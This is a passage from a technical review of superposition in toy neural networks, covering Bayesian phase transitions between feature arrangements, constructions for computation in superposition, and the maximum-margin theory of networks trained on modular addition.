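Chen and colleagues first asked which arrangement a Bayesian learner would choose. Such a learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and, instead of following a gradient, updates these probabilities on N training examples to get the posterior. Settings with a higher loss lose probability exponentially as N grows.

A region of weights can have a high total probability because its minimum loss is very low, or because it contains many settings whose loss is close to that minimum. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second property. The volume of weights whose loss is within a small ε of the region's minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means a larger volume of near-optimal weights.

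In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The six-feature network has 12 weights and 6 biases, or 18 parameters in total. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but any other small change raises it, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and negative bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. If the sixth bias is positive, it must take one exact value, and λ is again 8.5.

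Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with such flat directions, combines loss and volume in a quantity called the free energy:

F ≈ N × loss + λ log N + constant

The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. Since N grows faster than log N, a roomier region can win with few examples, but the region with the lower loss wins eventually. Moving from pentagon to hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. The constant rises by about 2.75, because the prior favours small weights and the hexagon's are larger. The two free energies are equal when

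0.02055 N = 1.5 log N + 2.75

which gives N = 601.

To test this, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten datasets of each size, using a Markov chain, a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their probability. The most common arrangement changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, as predicted. The exact agreement depends partly on the constant, which the theory does not determine and which they estimated from the prior alone. Without it, the formula predicts the change at about 445 examples.

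The random walk also has trouble moving between arrangements. In a run with 4,000 examples, where the hexagon should dominate, most chains started at the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left it.

### Where gradient training stopped

Chen and colleagues then trained the same six-feature network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the critical points they had calculated. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, and some then acquired the positive sixth bias. They never saw a run go from a pentagon to a hexagon, and they suggest that this step may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment.

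The formulas show why it is hard for training to turn a pentagon into a hexagon. If the pentagon's sixth feature has a short direction and a sufficiently negative bias, its output is stuck at zero, as many outputs for dropped features were in the networks of Guo and colleagues. The feature then gets no gradient to move it towards its place in a hexagon. If the sixth output has a positive bias instead, Chen and colleagues found that the loss rises in every direction except rotation, so the pentagon is a true local minimum, with a loss 28 percent above the hexagon's. Training a linear autoencoder does not get stuck in either of these ways.

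These experiments do not measure how often ordinary training reaches the predicted arrangements, because the runs started from unusual points. In one set, every run began at a square with a little noise added. Chen and colleagues chose this start to make the runs pass through critical points with high loss, and they show seven runs out of 30 seeds that moved from one critical point to another. In the other set, 400 runs began at samples from the posterior given only 100 examples.

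Neubauer and Assis later trained a similar network with 200 seeds at each of ten levels of sparsity, starting from noisy squares, and with another 200 starting from a hexagon. For the sparsest inputs the hexagon had the lowest loss, but runs that started from squares did not often reach it. Many of these runs ended with one or more outputs stuck at zero, which seemed to be the main reason for their higher loss. Hexagons were more common in a few extra runs with a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.005, so the failure to reach the hexagon depends partly on training settings.

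### Do six independent features form a hexagon?

Elhage and colleagues show a trained network with six features arranged as a hexagon, but note that independent features would not form this arrangement. Their features came in three correlated pairs, and both features in a pair were always active together.

Correlation between features changes which overlaps are harmful. Two features that always occur together cancel every time if they point in opposite directions. In the trained networks, correlated features were at right angles when there was room and otherwise side by side. Features that never occur together ended up opposite each other, which is harmless because they never cancel. For three correlated pairs in a plane, the result is a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. When these features became less sparse, the two directions in each pair merged into one, and the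 network stored only the combined strength of the two features.

In Chen and colleagues' model, independent features have their lowest known loss in a hexagon, which seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues' remark about independent features. But Chen and colleagues' data favours crowded arrangements because two features are never active at once. Neubauer and Assis varied the sparsity and found that the hexagon was best when features were inactive at least 96.4 percent of the time. At 93.8 percent the best solution was a pentagon, and at 81.1 percent it was one of various four-cornered shapes. Elhage and colleagues do not give the sparsity behind their remark, but their five-feature experiment used 95 percent, which lies between the hexagon and pentagon results. Their independent features may have been active too often for a hexagon to be best, or a hexagon may have been best and training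 failed to find it. The sparsity and the losses of several runs would show which explanation is right.

The hexagon's loss depends on the data. In the experiments of Neubauer and Assis, active features always had the value 1. A hexagon with directions of length √2 and biases of −1 then has zero loss when one feature is active at a time. The active output is 2 − 1 = 1, its neighbours are 1 − 1 = 0, and the rest are negative, so ReLU sets them to 0. With values spread between 0 and 1, as in the data of Chen and colleagues, the same weights have a loss of 0.083, which is higher than a pentagon's. This difference in data is enough to explain the difference between the two hexagons, though Neubauer and Assis attribute it to a gap in the earlier list of critical points.

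### What the spectral theory proves

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix F = WWᵀ to explain more generally why features separate into small groups at right angles to each other, as they did in the tegum products in the 30-dimensional networks. For any direction in the hidden space, F gives the sum of the features' squared components along it.

They prove that the dimensionalities of all features add up to at most m, assuming that the features span all m dimensions. The sum reaches m only if every feature direction is an eigenvector of F, meaning that F stretches it without turning it. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so the features fall into groups that cannot interfere with each other. Each group forms a tight frame, which means that the features' squared components along any direction in the group's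 span add up to the same total. A feature's dimensionality is then its squared length divided by its group's eigenvalue. For a triangle combined with an antipodal pair, the eigenvalues are 3/2 and 2, which gives the observed dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2.

The proof assumes that the sum reaches m. Results from 3,200 trained networks support this assumption. The networks had 1,024 equal features and covered widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity, with two seeds for each setting. The sum was close to m but fell slightly short at high sparsity. Ivanov and colleagues do not prove that minimising the loss leads to this condition, and they offer only a hypothesis for why the resulting shapes persist under gradient descent.

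For the narrow networks, the observation is weak evidence that training produced the structure, for the same reason that closeness to the Welch bound is. With n random directions of equal length, the sum is about nm/(n + m − 1). For 1,024 features in 16 dimensions, this is 15.8, close to the maximum of 16 before any training. In 512 dimensions it is only 342, so a sum close to 512 is stronger evidence that training had an effect. Guo and colleagues likewise limit precise shapes to networks with few active features and few dimensions.

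Like the Welch bound, the theorem can't be used to distinguish an optimal arrangement from one where training got stuck. In a plane, the sum is 4 × 1/2 for a square, 5 × 2/5 for a pentagon and 6 × 1/3 for a hexagon. All three equal 2, although their losses for six features differ by more than a factor of two. The theorem limits which shapes are possible once the space is full, but finding the best one requires comparing their losses.

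### Scoring only the active features

All the arrangements so far depend on a loss that counts unwanted signals in inactive outputs. If the loss counts only the error on an active target feature, the limit on how many features fit in a plane disappears, even without ReLU.

If 100 directions of length one are spaced evenly around a circle and one feature is active with value x, that feature's output is x times the squared length of its direction. This equals x, so the loss is zero. The same holds for 1,000 directions. The active feature can also be identified, because its output is the largest.

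Under the ordinary loss, this arrangement would be far worse than storing nothing. When a feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours have outputs of 0.998, and the squared errors over all inactive outputs add up to 49. Storing nothing would give a loss of 1.

The advantage under the target-only loss remains with some background activity. Suppose the target's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and each of the other 99 features is active with probability 0.95, at a value between 0 and 0.1. With a suitable bias, the average squared error on the target is about 0.045, compared with 0.083 for always outputting the target's average. But the largest output usually belongs to a feature whose direction is close to the target's, so a later layer could no longer identify the target.

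## Computing more functions than there are neurons

The toy networks described so far store and reproduce features. They apply ReLU only at the output, once per feature, so they never compute more nonlinear functions than they have ReLUs. Computation in superposition is the harder task of computing more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than a layer has neurons (hidden units followed by ReLU). Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to output the absolute values of its inputs, which it does by sharing neurons among them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this result establishes the mechanism only in that toy setting.

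### Constructions with guaranteed errors

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build such a layer by hand. In its main task, universal AND, the input is m features that are each on (1) or off (0), with at most s on at once, and the layer must compute, for every pair, whether both are on. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

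In the construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features A and B gives an estimate of their AND. Suppose there are ten such neurons. If only A and B are on, all ten output 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are on, and C belongs to one of the ten subsets, that neuron outputs 1 and the average is 0.1 instead of 0. In a wider layer, such overlaps affect a smaller share of the neurons.

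Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer whose width grows only as a power of log m can keep every pair's error below a chosen ε on every allowed input. If the input features are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √m. Networks of width about m^(2/3) can emulate deep logical circuits of width m by alternating such layers with layers that reduce accumulated errors, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

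These results concern very large m. The width in the first proof contains a factor of log⁸ m, which is about five million for m = 1,000. That factor alone is far larger than the number of neurons needed to give each pair its own. The theorem therefore gives no useful width for small layers.

Requiring a small error on every output is also different from requiring a small total squared error. With ε = 0.1, the squared errors on 499,500 outputs could add up to almost 5,000. If three features are on, a layer that always outputs zero has a total squared error of only 3, even though it gets three pairs wrong.

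Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights, a suitable readout can recover all the ANDs. They take this as a reason to think real networks may well use their construction. But gradient descent still has to find the readout, which may not reduce the loss. They warn that a feature can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it.

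Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. This lower bound reflects the amount of information the weights must contain to specify which operations to perform. Universal AND is one fixed task, so a narrower layer can compute it.

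The width a construction needs also depends on how one counts errors. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stored m features along random directions, with k of them active, and studied how many dimensions the stored vector needs before a threshold rule can read every pairwise AND. When k is very small compared with m, and the threshold lies midway between the scores for one and two active features, the vector needs about 8k log m dimensions for all outputs to be correct with high probability. It needs 16k log m for the expected number of errors to go to zero. The outputs share features, so an unlucky input can produce many errors at once, which raises the average number of errors even when such inputs are rare. Choosing the best threshold lowers the two widths to 2k log m and 4k log m.

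### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to have this capacity, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network has 50 neurons and 100 inputs. Each input is active with probability 0.01, and its value when active is between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

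A fixed random embedding assigns each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The residual connection carries the embedded input directly to the output, bypassing the neurons, and the network reads each feature there along its own direction. This connection supplies the xᵢ terms, and the neurons have to supply the 100 ReLUs.

The baseline dedicates one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature contributes a loss of ReLU(xᵢ)², which averages 1/6 when the feature is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all the features alike, but its outputs were too low. For an input of 1, it output about 1.6 instead of 2.

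Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They could not determine whether it did, so they gave it a separate name, "compressed computation".

### The mixing term

Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the direct path delivers xᵢ plus small amounts of the other inputs. To match the target, the neurons must also cancel this leakage. What they actually have to compute is

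ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) separated the two parts. They removed the embedding and the direct path, trained a plain one-layer network on the formula above, and got the same behaviour. They could then change M without changing the rest of the task.

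With M set to zero, the trained network no longer beat the baseline. As they increased the size of M from zero, the loss fell smoothly and then rose again. To test whether the mixing only helps training find a good way to compute the ReLUs, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately rose to the baseline or above.

The weights supported the same conclusion, since the neurons' directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the 50 strongest of M's 100 directions. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network without training, by factorising M, and it beat the baseline too. Its weights looked different from the trained ones and its loss was higher, so they had identified the source of the advantage but not fully explained the trained solution.

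A short calculation for inputs with one active, positive feature shows why the mixing helps. Fifty neurons can carry at most 50 independent directions to the output. Without mixing, the target has 100 directions of equal size, so the neurons lose at least half of the total squared signal. The loss on these inputs is therefore at least 1/12, which equals the baseline. Mixing makes some directions of the target larger than others. A network can then lose less than half by carrying the 50 largest, much as a linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance. For the embedding of Braun and colleagues, a rough estimate of this kind gives a loss of about 0.06, close to what the trained network reached.

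The network had therefore found a good solution to its training objective. The mistake was to compare it with a baseline for an objective without the mixing term.

### Errors raised to the fourth power

If squared error does not reward sharing neurons, another loss might. Suppose there are two features and one neuron, and one feature is active with value 1. A dedicated neuron takes only the first feature as input and reproduces it. A shared neuron takes both features as input and sends a fixed fraction of its activation to each output.

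| Neuron | Errors, first feature active | Errors, second feature active | Average squared error | Average fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dedicated to the first feature | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| shared, fraction 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| shared, fraction 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.155 |

The averages are over the two cases, with the errors on both outputs added together. The dedicated neuron has a lower squared error than the last row but a much higher fourth-power error. Halving an error divides its square by 4 but its fourth power by 16, so using the fourth power favours many moderate errors over a few large ones.

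Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, applied this idea to the task of Braun and colleagues. They removed the direct path, which leaves ReLU(xᵢ) as the target, and made each of the 100 inputs active with probability 0.02. When trained on squared error, the 50 neurons learned half the features and ignored the other half. When trained on fourth-power error, they handled all 100 about equally well. The network with dedicated neurons scored 28 times worse on that loss. Networks trained with the other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly, and ten seeds gave nearly identical results.

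Their comparison of individual features makes the gain look broader than it is, because it measures the error on a feature only when that feature is positive and leaves out the signal that leaks into the other 99 outputs. When a single feature is active at value 1, the network's output for that feature is about 0.81 on average, an error of 0.19. But 50 neurons can't produce 100 outputs of that size without leakage, and the squared errors on the other outputs must add up to at least 0.65 on average. The total squared error for such inputs is therefore at least 37 percent higher than with dedicated neurons. If the leakage is spread evenly, each of the other outputs is off by about 0.08, and the fourth powers of these errors add up to only 0.004.

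An existence proof such as the one by Hänni and colleagues shows what some setting of the weights can do. The training objective favours those weights only if they score better than the alternatives. Here, the shared solution found with fourth-power error scores worse on squared error than dedicated neurons when one feature is active, but other ways of sharing tie with dedicated neurons (second row of the table). Trained networks' consistent use of dedicated neurons must then come from inputs with several active features or from the training method.

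### The learned code

In the solution found with fourth-power error, the input weights fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and the other near −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, a set that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the feature's codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature's codeword, the largest output was always the second feature's, so the set of active neurons identifies the feature.

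The output weights, which read the codewords, are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The pseudoinverse is the matrix that best undoes another matrix, as measured by squared error. Replacing the trained output weights with it raised the loss by 15 percent.

They then built networks from codewords and only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. For some of these networks they designed the codewords themselves, picking five neurons for each, either at random or so that every neuron was in the same number of codewords.

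| Codewords | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| taken from the trained network | 1.13 |
| designed, equal use of neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| designed, random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| designed, equal use of neurons | 1.67 |
| designed, random | 1.90 |

It hardly matters which neurons a feature gets, as long as the codewords overlap little and use the neurons evenly. This is good evidence that the description captures the main mechanism. The trained network still has a lower loss than every designed one, so none of the designed networks is optimal. Part of this gap comes from differences among the large input weights, which tend to be smaller for neurons that belong to more codewords. Nobody has derived the minimum of this objective, so we can't say how often training reaches it.

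The codewords resemble the random subsets used by Hänni and colleagues, although their proof covers logical inputs and this network takes continuous ones. Networks trained on universal AND itself match the sparse construction less closely. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found dense circuits in small networks trained on that task, and the earlier post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* also reports key differences from the construction. Constructions can also perform worse than trained networks. In Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), hand-built layers for storing facts scale with size at the best possible rate but fall short of trained layers by a factor of 6 to 10.

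### A code that allows rare mistakes

In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found binary codes in a network trained on a different task and loss. The input is a weighted mixture of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and the network has to assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct ones.

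A Bloom filter is a data structure that stores a set by marking several positions in a list for each member. An item passes the membership check if all its positions are marked. Members always pass, but a non-member occasionally passes too, because the members have marked all its positions. Similarly, each token in Gibson's network has its own scattered set of large weights, and the output weights follow the same pattern as the input weights. Occasionally the correct tokens together cover the positions of an extra token, which then receives about the same probability as they do.

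The loss penalizes this kind of mistake only lightly. If five tokens are correct and the network divides the probability equally among six, the divergence is log(6/5), or 0.18. If it instead gives one of the five a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other four, the divergence is 0.88, and it grows without limit as the missed token's probability approaches zero. A code that always includes the correct tokens but sometimes adds an incorrect one therefore suits this loss well.

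Gibson's result therefore extends the evidence for learned binary codes beyond fourth-power error. Gibson's network is almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few, whereas the construction of Hänni and colleagues keeps the error small on every allowed input. Gibson's hand-built filter explains the false positives, but not how close to equal the trained network makes the probabilities of the correct tokens.

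## Modular addition and the maximum-margin theorem

For addition modulo p, researchers have an exact theorem about the best network and a detailed description of trained ones. Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The network receives two numbers, a and b, scores every possible answer c, and outputs the c with the highest score.

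### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30 percent of all pairs and weight decay. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, and ordinary layers of neurons. The model soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

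From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is a frequency. It then adds the angles of a and b using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

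For example, let p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1. The two angles are 154.3 and 308.6 degrees. The identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees, the angle of the number 2. The correct answer is 2, since 3 + 6 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

With p = 7 there are three different frequencies, and each one alone gives some wrong answers a fairly high score. Adding the three scores solves this:

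| Steps between c and the correct answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the transformer used only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in its scores.

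### From the loss to the margin

Many other networks can add modulo p, including ones that memorise every pair, so a theory has to explain why training produces waves. The proposed explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, which classification networks normally use. This loss turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Once every answer is correct, making all the weights larger increases each correct answer's lead over the other answers and lowers the loss further. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights can keep growing forever.

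The important property of the weights is then their direction, meaning their proportions to one another. A direction's normalised margin is the smallest lead, across the data points, of the correct answer over the highest-scoring wrong one when the weights are scaled to a norm, or total size, of 1. When the weights are large, the data points with the smallest lead contribute almost all of the loss, so a direction with a larger normalised margin has a lower loss at the same norm.

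Two theorems about homogeneous networks make this more precise. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that when the loss includes a penalty on the norm of the weights, the normalised margin of its global minima approaches the largest possible value as the penalty's strength goes to zero. This does not establish whether training finds those minima.

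The other theorem covers training without a penalty. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) shows that once the loss is low enough, the weights tend towards a direction that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights for which every lead is at least 1. Like a zero gradient in an unconstrained problem, the KKT conditions hold at every optimum but can also hold at other points. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the result to other training methods, each of which has its own norm. For example, the norm for a method that uses only the sign of each gradient component is the size of the largest weight.

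Vardi and colleagues (2022) showed that the limit of training need not have the largest margin. It need not even be a local optimum. For example, suppose a network with two neurons is trained on one data point, each neuron's output is proportional to the cube of its size, and each supplies half of the required lead. By symmetry, this arrangement satisfies the KKT conditions. But the sum of the squared weights is slightly smaller if one neuron supplies 60 percent and the other 40, and 21 percent smaller if one neuron supplies everything. Training can still converge to the equal split, because two neurons that start out identical receive identical gradients and stay identical. Random starting weights would break this symmetry.

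Neither theorem proves that gradient descent with a small penalty reaches the global minimum, so researchers have to test that by training networks.

### The theorem for quadratic neurons

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, found the exact maximum-margin solution for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has an input weight u for every value of a, an input weight v for every value of b, and an output weight w for every answer c. It adds

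(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of c. Doubling all the weights multiplies the scores by eight, so the output grows as the cube of the weights. For the norm, Morwani and colleagues take the length of each neuron's full list of weights, cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root. We can call this the matched norm, because it uses the same power as the output.

They prove that if p is an odd prime and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest normalised margin over all p² pairs is

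√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

which is about 0.00046 for p = 71. In every network that reaches it, each active neuron uses exactly one frequency, and its three lists of weights are cosine waves of equal height. The shifts of the two input waves add up to the shift of the output wave. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The proof starts with an upper bound on the margin. It averages the lead over all pairs instead of taking the smallest, and it measures each lead against the average wrong answer instead of the highest-scoring one. The bound is the sum of the neurons' separate contributions.

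Expanding the square gives u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b. The first two terms contribute nothing on average. For any fixed a, each answer is correct for exactly one b, so a term that depends only on a adds as much to wrong answers as to correct ones on average. This leaves only the product 2u_a v_b w_(a+b).

A Fourier transform rewrites each list of weights as a sum of waves. In this form, the neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. Because the strengths are multiplied, concentrating them in fewer frequencies gives a larger total. If a neuron divides its squared length equally between two frequencies, all three strengths at each frequency fall by a factor of √2. Each product is then 35 percent of the single-frequency value, and the two add up to 71 percent of it. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency,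 and its average lead equals the value in the formula.

A single neuron's lead varies from pair to pair, so its true margin is lower than its average lead. Morwani and colleagues complete the proof with a network of 4(p − 1) neurons, eight for each frequency, whose shifts cancel everything except the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). With all frequencies equally strong, every wrong answer gets the same score, as in the last column of the table for p = 7, and the true margin equals the upper bound. An optimal network must therefore include every frequency, because otherwise some wrong answers would score higher than others.

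This is a stronger result than the comparisons of candidates in the earlier sections, because it covers every possible setting of the weights.

### Tests of the theorem

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 quadratic neurons on all pairs for p = 71, with a small penalty on the matched norm. The margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all of each neuron's power (the squared strength of its waves) was at one frequency. Progress becomes very slow once the loss is small, so they doubled the step size ten times during training, from 0.05 to 51.2.

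They also trained a network with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, which the theorem does not cover. In a typical neuron, about 90 percent of the power was at one frequency. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why ReLU neurons are less pure. In the paper, ReLU neurons that started with a single frequency k acquired small amounts of its multiples, such as 2k, 3k and 5k. The calculated push towards the r-th multiple weakens roughly as 1/r², so one frequency still dominates.

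The method of proof also works for other tasks. In sparse parity, the input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the network must find the product of k particular ones. Morwani and colleagues prove that if the neurons raise their input to the power k, a maximum-margin network ignores all irrelevant inputs and gives the relevant ones weights of equal size. A network trained with n = 10 and k = 4 had these properties, and its margin approached the predicted maximum. Morwani and colleagues also extend the theorem to certain groups in which the order of multiplication matters.

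Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, generalise the theorem to sums of k numbers. Their guarantee requires 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, four times as many for each additional number. They tested it for four numbers and p = 47, with exactly the required 2,944 neurons. Although they trained on only half the possible inputs, almost every neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 23 frequencies.

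### Why a network may keep only a few frequencies

The transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues had single-frequency neurons, as in the theorem, but it used five frequencies instead of all 56. One possible reason is that ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is not the matched norm for quadratic neurons.

Suppose k quadratic neurons share a fixed output equally. Since output grows as the cube of length, each neuron needs a length of k^(−1/3), compared with 1 for a single neuron producing the whole output. Under the matched norm, the cubed lengths add up to k × 1/k = 1, the same as for one neuron. Under the ordinary penalty, the squared lengths add up to k × k^(−2/3) = k^(1/3), so the penalty is twice as large with eight neurons as with one.

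Using more frequencies requires more neurons, because each frequency needs several of them to cancel unwanted terms. But it also increases the lead of the correct answer relative to the total height of the waves. We can compare these effects for p = 113 by supposing that all waves have equal height and that every frequency has the same number of quadratic neurons. The two cost columns show the penalty for achieving the same lead, relative to a network with all 56 frequencies:

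| Frequencies used | Lead when each wave has height 1 | Cost, sum of cubed lengths | Cost, sum of squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.0015 | 650 | 20 |
| the five in the transformer | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| all 56 | 56.5 | 1 | 1 |

Using all 56 frequencies is best under the matched norm. With ordinary weight decay, the penalty is 27 percent lower for the five frequencies than for all 56, so the theorem's solution is no longer optimal. A single frequency has a high penalty under both, because neighbouring answers get almost the same score.

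For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the output grows as the square of the weights. Ordinary weight decay is then the matched penalty, and dividing the output among more neurons does not increase this penalty. This fits the finding that the neurons in Morwani and colleagues' ReLU networks spread over all frequencies under ordinary weight decay.

The transformer also has ReLU neurons, but it has more layers, so its output grows as a higher power of the scale of its weights. If the power is d, dividing the output among k separate units multiplies the ordinary penalty by k^(1 − 2/d), which favours using fewer units whenever d is above 2. This argument applies only loosely to the transformer because its neurons share their input layers. Its training data also differs from that of the network in the theorem, so the norm may not be the only reason the transformer uses so few frequencies.

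### Training on only some of the pairs

The theorem assumes that the training data contains all p² pairs, which leaves none to test generalisation. It therefore explains which solution is best on the training data but does not directly explain grokking.

The result also depends on the assumption. Morwani and colleagues describe a quadratic network that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair of inputs. One neuron responds to the sum of the two inputs and the other subtracts the response to their difference, so they raise the score of the right answer for that pair and have no effect on any other pair. This network fits the data perfectly without using a few clean frequencies. For p = 71, its margin under the matched norm is at most about 0.000076, or one sixth of the maximum.

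With fewer training pairs, a lookup table needs fewer neurons and can make each one larger, so its margin is inversely proportional to the number of pairs. The network in the theorem gives the correct answer the same lead on every pair, so leaving out pairs does not change its margin. For p = 71, a sufficiently wide lookup table therefore has the larger margin when trained on less than about a sixth of the pairs, so the theorem's solution can't be optimal there, even though the lookup table does not generalize to new pairs.

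For p = 113, the crossover is at about 13 percent of the pairs, well below the 30 percent that Nanda and colleagues used. At 30 percent, waves still have a larger margin than this particular lookup table, but that doesn't prove they have the largest possible margin on those pairs.

With partial data, weight decay also takes time to act. When He and colleagues trained a network on 75 percent of the pairs for p = 23, it first memorised the training pairs with neurons in which one frequency was already strong but others were still present. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and the loss on the remaining pairs fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that the wave-based mechanism formed before test accuracy jumped, and that grokking did not occur without regularisation such as weight decay.

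### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can have the same kind of waves in their weights and still compute the answer differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers with p = 59. One had normal attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on a and b. The other had constant attention, which can only add the two inputs before the ReLU neurons.

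The network with normal attention used the method described by Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It adds the two angles and gives c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The other network averages the positions of a and b on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction depends on a + b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices, which is why they call this method the pizza. The neurons then double the midpoint's angle, which makes opposite slices count as the same answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) investigates how the neurons do this and explains it as numerical integration. The resulting score is

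|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are small. On a circle with 12 numbers, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish them even though their sums are 8 and 10.

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. Accuracy rose from 33 percent of pairs with this circle alone to 91 percent with three circles, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. They report that networks changed abruptly from one method to the other as they varied the width and the strength of attention. Some networks used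 several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel.

The clock formula is closer to the maximum-margin solution than the pizza formula. In the optimal quadratic network, the correct answer has the same lead for every input pair (a, b), whereas in a single pizza the lead depends on a − b. Quadratic neurons can produce clock scores without attention because squaring the sum u_a + v_b yields the product 2u_a v_b, and a group of neurons can cancel the remaining terms.

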